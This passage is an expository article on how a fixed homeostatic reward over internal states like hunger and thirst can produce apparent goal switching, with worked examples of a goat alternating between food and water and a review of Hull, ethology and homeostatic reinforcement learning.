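# Homeostatic and internal-state rewards as explanations of apparent goal switching

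## What does it mean for a fixed reward to look like changing goals?

A homeostatic or internal-state reward measures how good things are for an agent, based on variables inside the agent, such as hunger, thirst or tiredness, as well as the world around it. Psychologists, neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists use such rewards to explain why a person or an animal seeks food at one moment and sleep at the next. A single reward that never changes may produce what looks like a series of different goals, because eating, drinking and resting change the variables on which the reward depends. "Apparent goal switching" means this behavior, whatever produces it.

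At noon, a woman walks from the hallway of her flat to the kitchen and eats a large sandwich. Twenty minutes later she is back in the hallway, and she goes to the bathroom and drinks from the tap. Ten minutes after that, she crosses the same hallway to the bedroom and takes a nap. An observer has to work out what she wants using only a log of her rooms and actions.

She may have wanted food, then water, then sleep, or she may have wanted to be fed, hydrated and rested all along, with each action changing which of these she lacked most. Both readings fit the log, but an observer would predict her next action differently depending on which one they used.

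### The basic vocabulary

The usual framework for such questions is the Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a world that responds to them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists have used this model to infer preferences from choices.

- State, s: everything about the situation that the model treats as relevant at one moment. For the observer with the log, s is a room.
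- Action, a: what the agent does there, such as eating or walking through a door.
- Reward function, R(s, a): a number for how good it is, for this agent, to take action a in state s.
- Policy, π(a | s): the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy describes behavior, and a reward function describes what the behavior is for.
- Discount factor, γ: a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a nap ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a nap now.
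- Markov property, p(s′ | s, a): the chance of each next state s′ depends on the present state and action alone. Once those are known, earlier history adds nothing.

The reward function R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that affects the reward. A record of which room a woman is in isn't enough. The value of a sandwich to her depends on whether she has just eaten one, and "kitchen" doesn't record that.

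Barring ties, an agent that solves a Markov decision process has one best action in each state. If the state were only the room the agent is in, it would leave the hallway by the same door every time. To explain why choices vary, economists have a standard method, which Rawat and Rust describe, of adding to the state a part that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent's choice can then look random to the observer even though the full state determines it. The usual version of this method draws the hidden part afresh at each step, so that, given the new observed state, it does not depend on its own previous value or on the agent's last action. Hunger does not fit this version, because it persists from one minute to the next and eating lowers it.

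The model can represent hunger as part of an internal state h, the variables inside the agent, such as energy level or tiredness, that affect what is rewarding and that an observer may not see. The full state is then the pair (s, h), and one fixed function R(s, h, a) can value a sandwich highly before lunch and hardly at all afterward. Adding variables to the state so that a fixed reward can depend on them is called state augmentation. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a version of this in which each internal variable has a set point, a level that the model treats the agent as trying to maintain, and reward comes from moving closer to the set points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the internal and external states as two systems with their own dynamics, linked by the resources that the agent finds outside and takes in. It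 also cautions against relying too much on the words "internal" and "external", because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to draw.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to find the reward function R that best explains a record of behavior (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …. Preference elicitation has the same aim, but the observer asks people what they value or offers them choices, and records answers of the form x ≻ y, "x over y". The hidden h is a problem for both methods. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the classical form of inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that the learner sees the agent's states and actions perfectly, which it can't do if h is hidden. In preference elicitation, a woman asked to choose between soup and a nap may honestly give one answer before lunch and the other after it.

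Even with perfect observation, behavior does not identify a single reward. Arora and Doshi note that many reward functions can explain a given record, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes every action equally good. Rawat and Rust give a less trivial case. In the usual model, where the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value, an observer can always fit the behavior perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. The woman left the hallway once by each of three doors, so each door gets a reward of log(1/3). These rewards reproduce her frequencies exactly, but they also predict that she is as likely to return to the kitchen minutes after eating a large sandwich as to take either of the other doors.

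### Three explanations of a change in behavior

Something changed between noon and half past twelve. It could have been her reward function, her internal state, or her beliefs and surroundings.

When a lifelong meat eater becomes a vegetarian out of conviction, his reward function changes from R₁ to R₂. He avoids meat whether he is hungry or full, and he will still avoid it next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a general framework for such changes, with a family of reward functions and a variable that specifies which one the person currently uses to judge things. A switching-reward model is a narrower version in which an unobserved label, the hidden mode, determines which of several reward functions is in force at each moment. On this account, the woman had a food reward at noon, a water reward at twenty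 past and a sleep reward at half past.

Someone who has just eaten breakfast may turn down a second one, even though they like breakfast as much as ever and will want it again tomorrow. The reward function R(s, h, a) is the same as before the meal, but the person's internal state h has changed. This temporary fall in the value of something after recent consumption is called satiation.

As for beliefs and surroundings, suppose the woman reads that the tap water is contaminated and stops drinking it. She is still thirsty and still wants water, but she now expects a different result from the same action. If the water company instead shuts off the supply, the world has changed, and she has no reason to stand at the tap. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain much more behavior in this way. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, an article on whether fixed tastes can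 explain all behavior, lays out three models, from least to most permissive. In the first, every change of preference comes from new information. The second also lets prior beliefs change, and only the third gives up fixed fundamental desires. Hunger fits the first model badly, because a person who has just eaten a sandwich has learned nothing new about sandwiches. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) starts from this sort of gap and attributes some changes of preference to experience or psychological change rather than to anything learned.

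The line between a changed reward and a changed internal state is harder to draw, and people have argued over it for decades. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain behavior without any changes in taste. Their best-known example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, which suggests that the reward changes. Stigler and Becker replied that the taste is constant, and that listening builds a stock of skill and experience, which they called consumption capital, so that an hour of music yields more appreciation. Consumption capital is an internal state under a fixed reward, but listening raises later demand for music, whereas eating reduces hunger and so lowers later demand for food.

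This reply is ingenious, but it proves less than it seems to. Anyone who can add enough variables can rewrite any change of taste as a fixed taste over a larger state. The vegetarian's convictions could go into h as well. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are, which seems the right test. Saying that the reward stayed fixed while the internal state changed is informative only if one can also say what changes the state, in which direction and how fast.

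Hunger meets that test well. In *Out of Control*, an essay on how bodily states affect choice, Loewenstein (1996) granted that one could formally treat hunger or pain as inputs into tastes, but argued that this would hide important differences. Hunger, thirst and sleepiness, which he grouped with emotions and cravings as "visceral factors", follow predictably from outside circumstances such as deprivation and don't permanently change how a person is disposed to behave. They usually change faster than tastes do. They also directly affect how well off someone is. With her consumption held constant, it is obvious whether she would be better off hungry or full, but whether she would be better off with different tastes is a philosophical puzzle. Loewenstein also held that tastes and visceral factors depend on different brain mechanisms. The differences useful to an observer with a log are the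 speed, the predictability and the return to normal.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that a hamburger's worth depends on hunger, and that a modeler can handle this by treating "I am hungry" as a fact about the environment, like the presence of an apple. They find this harder to defend when the hamburger is worth less because the person is nervous before an exam or is a committed vegetarian. They add that the problem has been easy to overlook partly because laboratory researchers tend to regard satiety as a nuisance. When a monkey working for sips of liquid is no longer thirsty enough to continue, the researcher usually ends the session, so a sip looks like a constant reward in the recorded data.

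Researchers who infer rewards from animal behavior have sometimes attributed goal switching to internal states but modeled it as a change of reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) takes up an earlier suggestion that animals' goals change over time because of fatigue, satiation and curiosity. Fatigue and satiation are internal states, but the method represents the result as discrete changes of reward function. That choice may be practical, since nobody has to measure the animal's fatigue, but a good fit from such a model is not by itself evidence that the animal's reward changed. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in learning from people. They think satiation should generally not count as a change of reward, and give the example of someone who does not want an AI assistant to serve breakfast right after breakfast. They add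 that current learning methods do not separate satiation from preference, so the learned rewards will mix the two.

### Why the choice of explanation matters

The three explanations make different predictions about future behavior, so an observer can't just pick the most convenient one. A few situations show how the predictions differ.

Suppose a neighbor gives the woman a big lunch at a quarter to twelve. If hunger under a fixed reward sent her to the kitchen, she will now skip the kitchen at noon and want food again by evening. A lasting change of taste doesn't vary with meals, so the vegetarian refuses meat before lunch, after lunch and the next day. A switching-reward model makes no particular prediction about the early lunch unless its builder lets meals influence the switches, which partly reintroduces hunger under another name. If instead she avoids the kitchen because she believes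 the fridge is empty, a meal next door won't change that belief, but seeing a full fridge will correct it at once. An assistant that mistakes a full stomach for a lasting change of taste will record "does not want breakfast" at nine in the morning and be wrong by eight the next day.

Suppose she is now at a friend's house, where the spare bed is beside the front door and the kitchen is two floors up. A record of which door she takes at home is useless for predicting what she will do here. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts a learner that copies an expert driver's right turn at a particular intersection with one that looks for what the expert's route achieves. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that a reward function carries over to new settings better than a policy does, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable. An observer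 who models her with a fixed reward over hunger and tiredness can work out that she may well nap first, because the bed is close and the stairs are an effort. Her needs and her reward are the same as at home, and only the surroundings differ. An observer who forgot about the stairs would wrongly conclude that she had become fonder of sleep. If her reward switches, the observer must also know which reward is in force when she arrives.

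A reward that perfectly fits behavior at home may also fail to predict behavior in the friend's house. Rawat and Rust describe families of reward functions that imply identical behavior in one environment but different behavior once actions have different consequences. The log(1/3) reward belongs to such a family.

In the last situation, the agent can foresee a need. The woman is not hungry, but she is about to drive for five hours on a road with nowhere to stop. Suppose that eating now would cause her 1 unit of discomfort and that being hungry on the road would cause her 4 units, five steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the later discomfort is discounted to 4 × 0.9⁵, or about 2.4, so she eats before she leaves. With γ = 0.7, it is discounted to about 0.7, so she does not. A sufficiently patient agent with a fixed reward that covers her internal state therefore eats without being hungry, because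 the total she maximizes already includes her future hunger. Yoshida and colleagues treat this kind of preparation as a central feature of homeostatic reinforcement learning, and remark that people can generally predict when they will be hungry. An agent that serves only whichever reward is active at the moment has no reason to pack a sandwich while the food reward is off, but one that foresees its own switches and cares about its later rewards might do so.

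The forecast also depends on how well people predict their own needs, which makes it hard to tell from behavior alone whether a reward is fixed. Loewenstein argued that people give too little weight to the hunger, pain or craving they will feel in the future. *Predicting Hunger*, a paper on choices people make now for later, describes a natural shortcut in which people start from their present desires and adjust for expected changes in circumstances. This works when tastes are steady but goes wrong when hunger or fatigue changes them. A driver who sets off without a sandwich may have a reward that switches, or she may have a fixed reward and a poor idea of how hungry she will be by three o'clock.

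## How can one reward over hunger and thirst make behavior alternate?

A goat stands in a pen with hay and a water trough side by side. It is 6 units short of food and 5 units short of water. These are its deficits, meaning how far each internal variable lies below its set point, and the goat has no other needs. Its drive is a single number for how far its whole internal state is from the set points:

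D = hunger² + thirst²

At the start, D = 36 + 25 = 61. Each bite lowers hunger by 2 and each sip lowers thirst by 2. The goat can't do both at once, so at every step it takes whichever action lowers its drive more, and it stops when neither would lower it.

| Step | Hunger | Thirst | Fall in drive from a bite | Fall in drive from a sip | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 36 − 16 = 20 | 25 − 9 = 16 | eat |
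| 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 − 4 = 12 | 25 − 9 = 16 | drink |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 − 4 = 12 | 9 − 1 = 8 | eat |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 9 − 1 = 8 | drink |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | eat |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | stop |

The goat eats, drinks, eats, drinks and eats. Its first bite is worth 20, but a second bite right after it would be worth only 12, which is less than a sip is worth. In the last row, a sip would take thirst from 1 to −1, a surplus as bad as the shortage, so the goat stops with a drive of 1.

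Because the deficits are squared, reducing a large deficit earns more credit than reducing a small one by the same amount. In *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) used the same sum to score a simulated animal choosing between food and water, and considered this weighting biologically reasonable.

Three bites and two sips take the drive from 61 to 1 in any order, but alternating lowers it sooner. A goat chased away by a dog after two actions has a drive of 16 + 9 = 25 if it ate once and drank once, but 4 + 25 = 29 if it ate twice. Marshall and colleagues' simulated animal may also be interrupted at any moment, so it does better if it lets neither deficit stay large.

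### When the water is far from the food

Now the farmer moves the trough to the far end of the pen, and the goat starts at the hay. The reward for an action is the fall in drive, minus 6 if the goat has to cross the pen first.

| Step | Place | Hunger | Thirst | Reward for a bite | Reward for a sip | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hay | 6 | 5 | 20 | 16 − 6 = 10 | eat |
| 2 | hay | 4 | 5 | 12 | 16 − 6 = 10 | eat |
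| 3 | hay | 2 | 5 | 4 | 16 − 6 = 10 | cross and drink |
| 4 | water | 2 | 3 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 8 | drink |
| 5 | water | 2 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 | stop |

The sequence is now eat, eat, drink, drink, stop, which has two bouts (unbroken runs of the same choice). When the trough was beside the hay, the goat switched whenever a sip was worth more than a bite. With the trough far away, the sip has to be worth at least 6 more to make up for the penalty of the trip. After one bite the sip is worth 4 more, so the goat stays. After two it is worth 12 more, so the goat goes to the trough, and the same penalty then keeps it there. It never goes back for the last bite, which would be worth 4, because the trip would subtract 6.

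The goat's two bouts need only one crossing, so they earn 56 − 6 = 50. The earlier sequence would now need four crossings, so it would earn 60 − 24 = 36.

The goat's reward formula stayed the same throughout. The value of a bite fell from 12 at the second step to 4 at the third because hunger fell from 4 to 2. If the goat is back at the hay tomorrow with hunger 6 and thirst 5, it will repeat the same actions. An observer who sees only the actions could describe them just as well with a switching-reward model, which uses a food reward for the first two steps and a water reward for the next two.

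The goat is shortsighted, though, and would have done better to take a third bite before leaving the hay, for a total of 60 − 6 = 54. The third bite is worth only 4 and a sip is worth 10, but the sip would still be there afterward, while coming back for the bite would not be worth a second crossing. Whether a goat that plans ahead takes the third bite depends on its discount factor, γ. Staying for it is worth 4 + 10γ + 8γ², and leaving at once is worth 10 + 8γ, so the goat should stay if γ is above 0.75. A goat with γ = 0.9 eats three times and drinks twice, and a goat with the same needs and drive function but γ = 0.7 leaves after two bites. The length of a bout therefore depends on the discount factor as well as on hunger.

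### What happens without each ingredient

The alternation depends on diminishing returns from eating and drinking, the depletion of food and water reserves over time, the inability to do both at once, and the time or effort it takes to switch. Removing these factors one at a time shows what each contributes.

If the drive were hunger plus thirst, without squaring either, every bite and every sip would be worth 2 until that need ran out, and the goat would have no reason to meet its larger need first. If food counted for slightly more than water, the goat would eat three times and then drink twice, even with the trough beside the hay. It would switch once, because a full goat gains nothing by eating, but it would not alternate.

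Both tables come to an end because neither includes depletion. Marshall and colleagues left it out because they were modeling a period too short for new deficits to matter. Over longer periods the omission is serious. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an agent whose internal state doesn't change when it does nothing can rest forever once it reaches its set point. They made the internal state drift continuously instead.

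The goat alternates indefinitely if we change the example so that both deficits grow by 1 after every action. With the trough beside the hay, the goat eats, which takes it from hunger 6 and thirst 5 to hunger 5 and thirst 6. Then it drinks, which returns both deficits to their starting values. Each time, it chooses a reward of 20 over one of 16. With the trough at the far end, it takes two bites, then alternates between three sips and three bites.

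If the farmer offers wet mash, each mouthful lowers both hunger and thirst by 2, so eating and drinking no longer compete for the same moment. Three mouthfuls take the drive from 61 to 25, then 5, then 1, and there is nothing to alternate between. Real foods often contain more water than hay but less than mash. Marshall and colleagues suggested that the water in food may help explain why deprived animals sometimes eat before they drink.

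The goat's pattern of eating and drinking depends on the size of the penalty for crossing the pen. If the penalty is less than 4, the goat alternates exactly as it did with no penalty. Between 4 and 12 it takes two bites and then two sips, and between 12 and 16 it takes three bites and then two sips. Above 16 the shortsighted goat never leaves the hay, because no single sip is worth the trip, even though two sips together would lower its drive by 24.

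Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, found the same lengthening in a more elaborate model, inspired by an experiment in which captive mink pushed through weighted doors to reach different activities. His simulated mink feeds, drinks and rests in a repeating cycle, and going through a door takes effort, however long it then stays. When Grafen made both the food door and the water door heavier, all the bouts grew longer, including resting, because a longer cycle means going through fewer doors per hour. When he made only the water door heavier and kept the order of activities fixed, feeding and drinking bouts lengthened equally, since the mink still went through each door once per cycle. When he let it divide twelve bouts between feeding and drinking as it liked, the heavier water door shifted it from six of each to fewer, longer drinking bouts.

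Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on several species, including grasshoppers, locusts and rabbits, in which animals stayed longer at each resource and switched less when resources were farther apart. But longer visits are weak evidence that a need like hunger drives the switching, because making switching harder has the same effect when animals switch for other reasons. For example, an animal that leaves a bush because it is running out of food there should stay longer if the next bush is farther away, even if its hunger never changes. Marshall and colleagues also describe laboratory schedules in which the chance of a reward at one lever rises with the time since the animal last tried it. The animal should then switch because the other lever has become more likely to give a reward, and it should again switch less often when switching takes longer.

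### Where the idea came from

The idea that relief from a need rewards behavior is older than reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Clark Hull put it at the center of *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull defined a need as a departure from the conditions of food, water or temperature that an organism requires to survive. In his theory, if a need falls promptly after an animal does something, the animal becomes more likely to do it again in the same situation.

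Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, compared the book with Hull's unpublished notebooks and found that Hull wavered over whether reward comes from a fall in the bodily need or in the sensation that accompanies it, such as hunger pangs. One difficulty was that food takes time to digest, so the need falls too late to reward eating. The goat's table avoids this problem by assuming that each bite lowers hunger at once. In his 1949 revision of the whole system, *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull settled on a fall in the sensory signals characteristic of the need.

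Hull's drive also works differently from the goat's. The goat picks whichever action would lower its drive more. In Hull's theory, a fall in drive after an action strengthens the habit, and the drive present later multiplies the strength of existing habits. Drive energizes habits in general, and to some extent even those learned under a different need, so a large drive does not by itself determine whether the animal eats or drinks. Gondra explains that this depends on the sensation, because the animal has learned to do one thing when it feels hunger pangs and another when its mouth is dry. If two incompatible responses are both strong enough to occur, Hull's theory holds that only the stronger one does.

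In Hull's theory, hunger drive rose almost linearly for about the first three hours without food, peaked at about 59 hours, and then declined as starvation weakened the animal. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which defines reward as the fall in drive, was developed partly in response to failures of Hull's theory. Laurencon and colleagues note, for example, that the theory could not explain why animals eat before they need to.

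Ethologists, who study animal behavior as biologists, took a different approach. Jimenez-Rodriguez recounts an influential early model by Konrad Lorenz, in which each kind of behavior had its own reservoir of "energy" that filled until a valve opened and released the behavior. In the 1970s Richard Sibly and David McFarland treated an animal's needs together, as a position in a space with one axis for each need, and judged sequences of behavior by a sum of squares like the goat's.

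The goat's internal state is a point on such a map, with hunger on one axis and thirst on the other. Eating moves the point along the hunger axis and drinking moves it along the thirst axis. A boundary separates the states in which the tendency to eat is dominant from those in which the tendency to drink is. A bite lowers the goat's drive by hunger² − (hunger − 2)², or 4 × hunger − 4, and a sip lowers it by 4 × thirst − 4. The two reductions are equal when hunger equals thirst, so the boundary is the diagonal. Starting from hunger 6 and thirst 5, the goat crosses it with every action until the needs have nearly gone.

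A penalty for crossing the pen splits this boundary in two. With a penalty of 6, a goat at the hay leaves only when its thirst exceeds its hunger by more than 6/4, or 1.5. A goat at the trough leaves only when its hunger exceeds its thirst by more than 1.5. In the band between these two lines, a goat stays where it is. If two goats have the same reward and both have hunger 4 and thirst 5, one at the hay will keep eating and one at the trough will keep drinking. An observer therefore needs to know a goat's location, as well as its hunger and thirst, to predict what it will do.

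McFarland and Alasdair Houston developed the approach in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), and Houston and John McNamara extended it in *Models of Adaptive Behaviour* (1999). These books treat behavior as state-dependent optimization, which means finding the best action for each possible internal state. In a simple model by McNamara and Houston, the state is the animal's energy reserve. At each step the animal chooses one of two options, gains zero, one or two units of energy from food, and burns one unit, so its reserve falls by one, stays the same or rises by one. The probability of each outcome depends on the option.

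Suppose an animal needs a reserve of 5 units by nightfall and has one choice left. The steady option has a 10% chance of raising the reserve and a 10% chance of lowering it, while the risky option has a 40% chance of each. The average gain is zero for both. If the animal has 4 units, it should take the risky option, which is more likely to raise its reserve to 5. If it already has 5, it should take the steady option, which is less likely to drop it below 5. The animal is trying to survive the night in both cases, but an observer who couldn't see its reserve might think its taste for risk had changed.

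Grafen notes that researchers using such models usually start by assuming what the animal maximizes, in terms of evolutionary success, and then ask how its behavior achieves this. McFarland and Houston also discussed working in the other direction, from the behavior to what it maximizes, which they called the "inverse optimality approach". Inverse reinforcement learning has the same aim.

Grafen left internal states out of his model. Hunger can naturally be measured by how much an animal would eat if offered unlimited food, but he thought it much harder to define the corresponding state for play or sleep. In his model, the benefit of an activity depends on how long each bout lasts and how long the gaps between bouts are. For feeding, the gaps have a negative benefit because the stomach is emptying, so the time since the last meal largely takes the place of hunger. A model without internal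 states can still produce alternation and bouts, provided that past behavior affects the value of the next bout.

### Dithering between equal needs

An animal that always serves its larger need has no basis for choosing between food and water when it is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty and both are equally far away. Marshall and colleagues had to give their simulated animal slightly unequal deficits at the start, because with equal ones it would never have moved.

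A small difference or a little randomness gets the animal out of this deadlock, but a worse problem follows. By serving its larger need, the animal makes the two needs equal again, and a small change then reverses its preference. It takes a mouthful of food, becomes more thirsty than hungry, walks to the water, takes a sip and walks back. This is dithering, which *Inhibition and excitation shape activity selection* (Bose, Reina and Marshall, 2019) describes as frequent switching with little food intake. Dithering is harmless if moving takes no time, because the best strategy is then to make the deficits equal as fast as possible and keep them balanced, as earlier work by Houston and colleagues had shown. If moving does take time, the animal spends much of its time walking.

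The goat avoids dithering because its reward includes a penalty for the walk. Most remedies in the literature instead change how motivation works, so that the animal does not have to calculate the penalty. In 1985 Houston and Brian Sumida proposed positive feedback, in which the tendency to eat is the food deficit plus an extra term that grows as the animal eats and fades with time. If each unit of food lowers the deficit by 1 and adds 2 to the extra term, the first few mouthfuls make the animal keener to eat, even though it needs food less. Ludlow had suggested in 1976 that the current activity inhibits all the others until one of them becomes strong enough to take over.

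Marshall and colleagues combined positive feedback with cross-inhibition, in which each motivation constantly suppresses the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the deficits and v₁ and v₂ are the motivations to eat and drink, the motivation to eat changes according to

dv₁/dt = c₁ dx₁/dt + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

and the motivation to drink follows the same equation with the subscripts on x and v exchanged. A negative c₃ makes a motivation decay by itself, and a negative c₄ makes the other motivation push it down. To see why this helps, suppose that the two deficits are equal and constant. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the motivations changes at a rate of (c₃ − c₄) times its present size. With c₃ = −2 and c₄ = −3 the gap grows, so the animal becomes more committed to whichever activity has a slight lead. With c₃ = −2 and c₄ = −1 the gap shrinks, and the animal is soon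 back on the edge between eating and drinking.

They then varied the travel time and the chance of interruption, each over a tenfold range, and searched for the settings that left the smallest sum of squared deficits when the interruption came. In every case, the best settings they found had cross-inhibition stronger than decay. The exact optimum varied unpredictably, but any setting in the favorable region came within 3% of the best, while the best and worst settings differed by more than 12% on average. However, the search covered only motivations that follow this equation, and Marshall and colleagues left open what an animal without that constraint should do.

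Bose and colleagues later replaced the direct suppression with a shared inhibitory unit, which is closer to some models of brain circuits. They found that oscillating motivations can improve an animal's overall performance.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone which remedy an animal uses. Houston and Sumida found that their model and Ludlow's produced similar patterns, including behavior after an interruption. Stanford University (2023) reported that hungry and thirsty mice tend to repeat one choice many times and then suddenly switch, but each of these remedies could produce such long runs. With positive feedback or cross-inhibition, the internal state also includes more than hunger and thirst. Two animals with the same hunger, thirst and position may act differently because one has just been eating, so an observer who measured both deficits perfectly could still mistake a lingering motivation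 for a change of reward.

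## How does homeostatic reinforcement learning define reward, and what does it explain?

The goat's drive in the previous section was the sum of its squared hunger and squared thirst, so its hunger had no effect on the value of a sip. In real animals, one need often suppresses interest in another. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin proposed a more general drive that allows for this. They combined Hull's idea that relief from a need is rewarding with reinforcement learning, so that an agent could learn by trial and error which actions serve its needs. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the theory further and compared its simulations with animal experiments.

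The internal state is a list of levels, H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as blood sugar, water and body temperature, and each level has a set point hᵢ*. The drive is

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In words, raise each deviation from its set point to the power n, add the results, and take the m-th root. An outcome such as a mouthful of food changes the levels by amounts K = (k₁, …, k_N). Its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

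r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The original goat had n = 2 and m = 1. As before, a surplus counts the same as a shortage.

### What the two exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin required n > m > 1 because this reproduces four patterns in animal behavior. A portion is more rewarding when it is larger or the animal is more deprived, and less rewarding when the animal has other unmet needs. Animals also tend to avoid risk.

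A goat with n = 4 and m = 2 shows all four. When it isn't thirsty, its drive is the square root of hunger⁴, or hunger². A small meal that lowers its hunger by 2 is therefore again worth 20 at hunger 6 but only 12 at hunger 4. At hunger 6, a meal twice as large is worth 36 − 4 = 32. The goat also prefers a certain small meal, worth 20, to a coin toss between the large meal and nothing, worth 16 on average.

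Thirst makes food less valuable to this goat. The table gives the reward for a bite that lowers its hunger from 4 to 2.

| Thirst | Drive before the bite | Drive after the bite | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 3.2 |

The general reason is visible in the slope of the drive. Write x for hunger, y for thirst and S for xⁿ + yⁿ. The drive then rises with hunger at the rate

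∂D/∂x = (n/m) × xⁿ⁻¹ × S^(1/m − 1)

If m is greater than 1, the exponent on S is negative. More thirst makes S larger and the slope smaller, so removing a unit of hunger lowers the drive by less. If m = 1, the exponent is zero and thirst has no effect on the slope, as with the original goat.

The condition n > m makes the drive rise ever more steeply as a need deepens. With hunger alone, the drive is x^(n/m), where x is the distance from the set point, and this curves upward only if n > m. When it does, each further unit of food removes less drive than the one before, which explains both the effect of deprivation and the avoidance of risk. When m = n = 2, the drive is the Euclidean distance from the set point, and a goat that needed only food would value every bite equally, whether it was starving or nearly full.

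Some of the printed formulas contain slips. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin gave the inequality for competing needs the wrong sign, though they described the effect correctly in words. They also said that the formula gives Euclidean distance when m = n = 1, but it gives the sum of the deviations. In 2011, they had both right but stated the condition as m > n > 2, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal with no other needs.

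The evidence Keramati and Gutkin cite for the patterns includes experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each food reward than for the last. Rats will make more presses per reward before giving up when the portions are larger or when they are hungrier. Animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to fit such patterns, so the patterns don't test the theory. The claim about risk is more open to challenge. McNamara and Houston's animal, one unit of energy short of surviving the night, does best to gamble, and a drive that curves upward at every deficit would never lead it to gamble.

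### Why maximizing reward keeps the body near its set points

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize discounted reward, while a body needs to stay near its set points. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with this definition of reward, these are the same goal. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

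Each drive after D₀ appears twice, because the end of one step is the beginning of the next. D₁ appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which add up to −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

or, written as a sum, D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) D_t, with t running from 1 upward. The agent can't change D₀. If γ is below 1, it therefore earns the most reward by making the discounted sum of its future drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end at the set point, but the same algebra covers endless paths if the drive stays within some limit.

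If γ is 1, the intermediate drive values cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. The original goat therefore earns 60 whether it alternates between bites and sips or takes all three bites first. With γ = 0.9, alternating earns 52.6 and eating first earns 51.0, because alternating lowers the drive sooner. Without discounting, the goat would have no reason to eat today if it could eat the same amount at the end of the week.

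Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and they offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. The argument depends on their definition of reward. If an agent with a fixed lifetime were instead penalized at every moment by an amount equal to its drive, it would prefer early relief even without discounting (γ = 1). They also say that other kinds of discounting would work, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then slowly. The agent would still minimize a weighted sum of its drives, but those weights match the ones it puts on rewards only when discounting is exponential, as it is here.

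Yoshida and colleagues note that this reward is related to reward shaping, a technique from the 1990s for speeding up learning. In potential-based shaping, a designer gives every state s a score Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The bonuses cancel along any path, so they don't change which policy is best. If the score is minus the drive, the bonus is D(s) − γD(s′), and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

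D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The part in brackets is the shaping bonus, and the rest is a penalty proportional to the drive. An agent rewarded for relief therefore has the same optimal policies as one penalized for discomfort, in any environment, provided both use the same γ, below 1. Rewarding relief may help an agent learn, because the agent finds out at once whether a step helped. But an observer who sees only the optimal behavior can't tell which reward produced it.

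### Replies to Hull's critics

Critics of Hull pointed to animals that act before they have any need, rewards that relieve no need, and relief that does not act as a reward. The link to reinforcement learning helps explain the first two, and Keramati and Gutkin add an assumption to explain the third.

An animal that eats before it is hungry, or shivers before it is cold, raises its drive at that moment, so a theory based on immediate relief can't explain it. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin worked through an example in which a cue warns an animal that it is about to go somewhere cold. Suppose that the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees, and that shivering now would raise it by k degrees. The animal will be k degrees too warm, then 2 − k degrees too cold, and then back to normal. With a squared drive, its total reward is

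−(1 − γ) × [k² + γ(2 − k)²]

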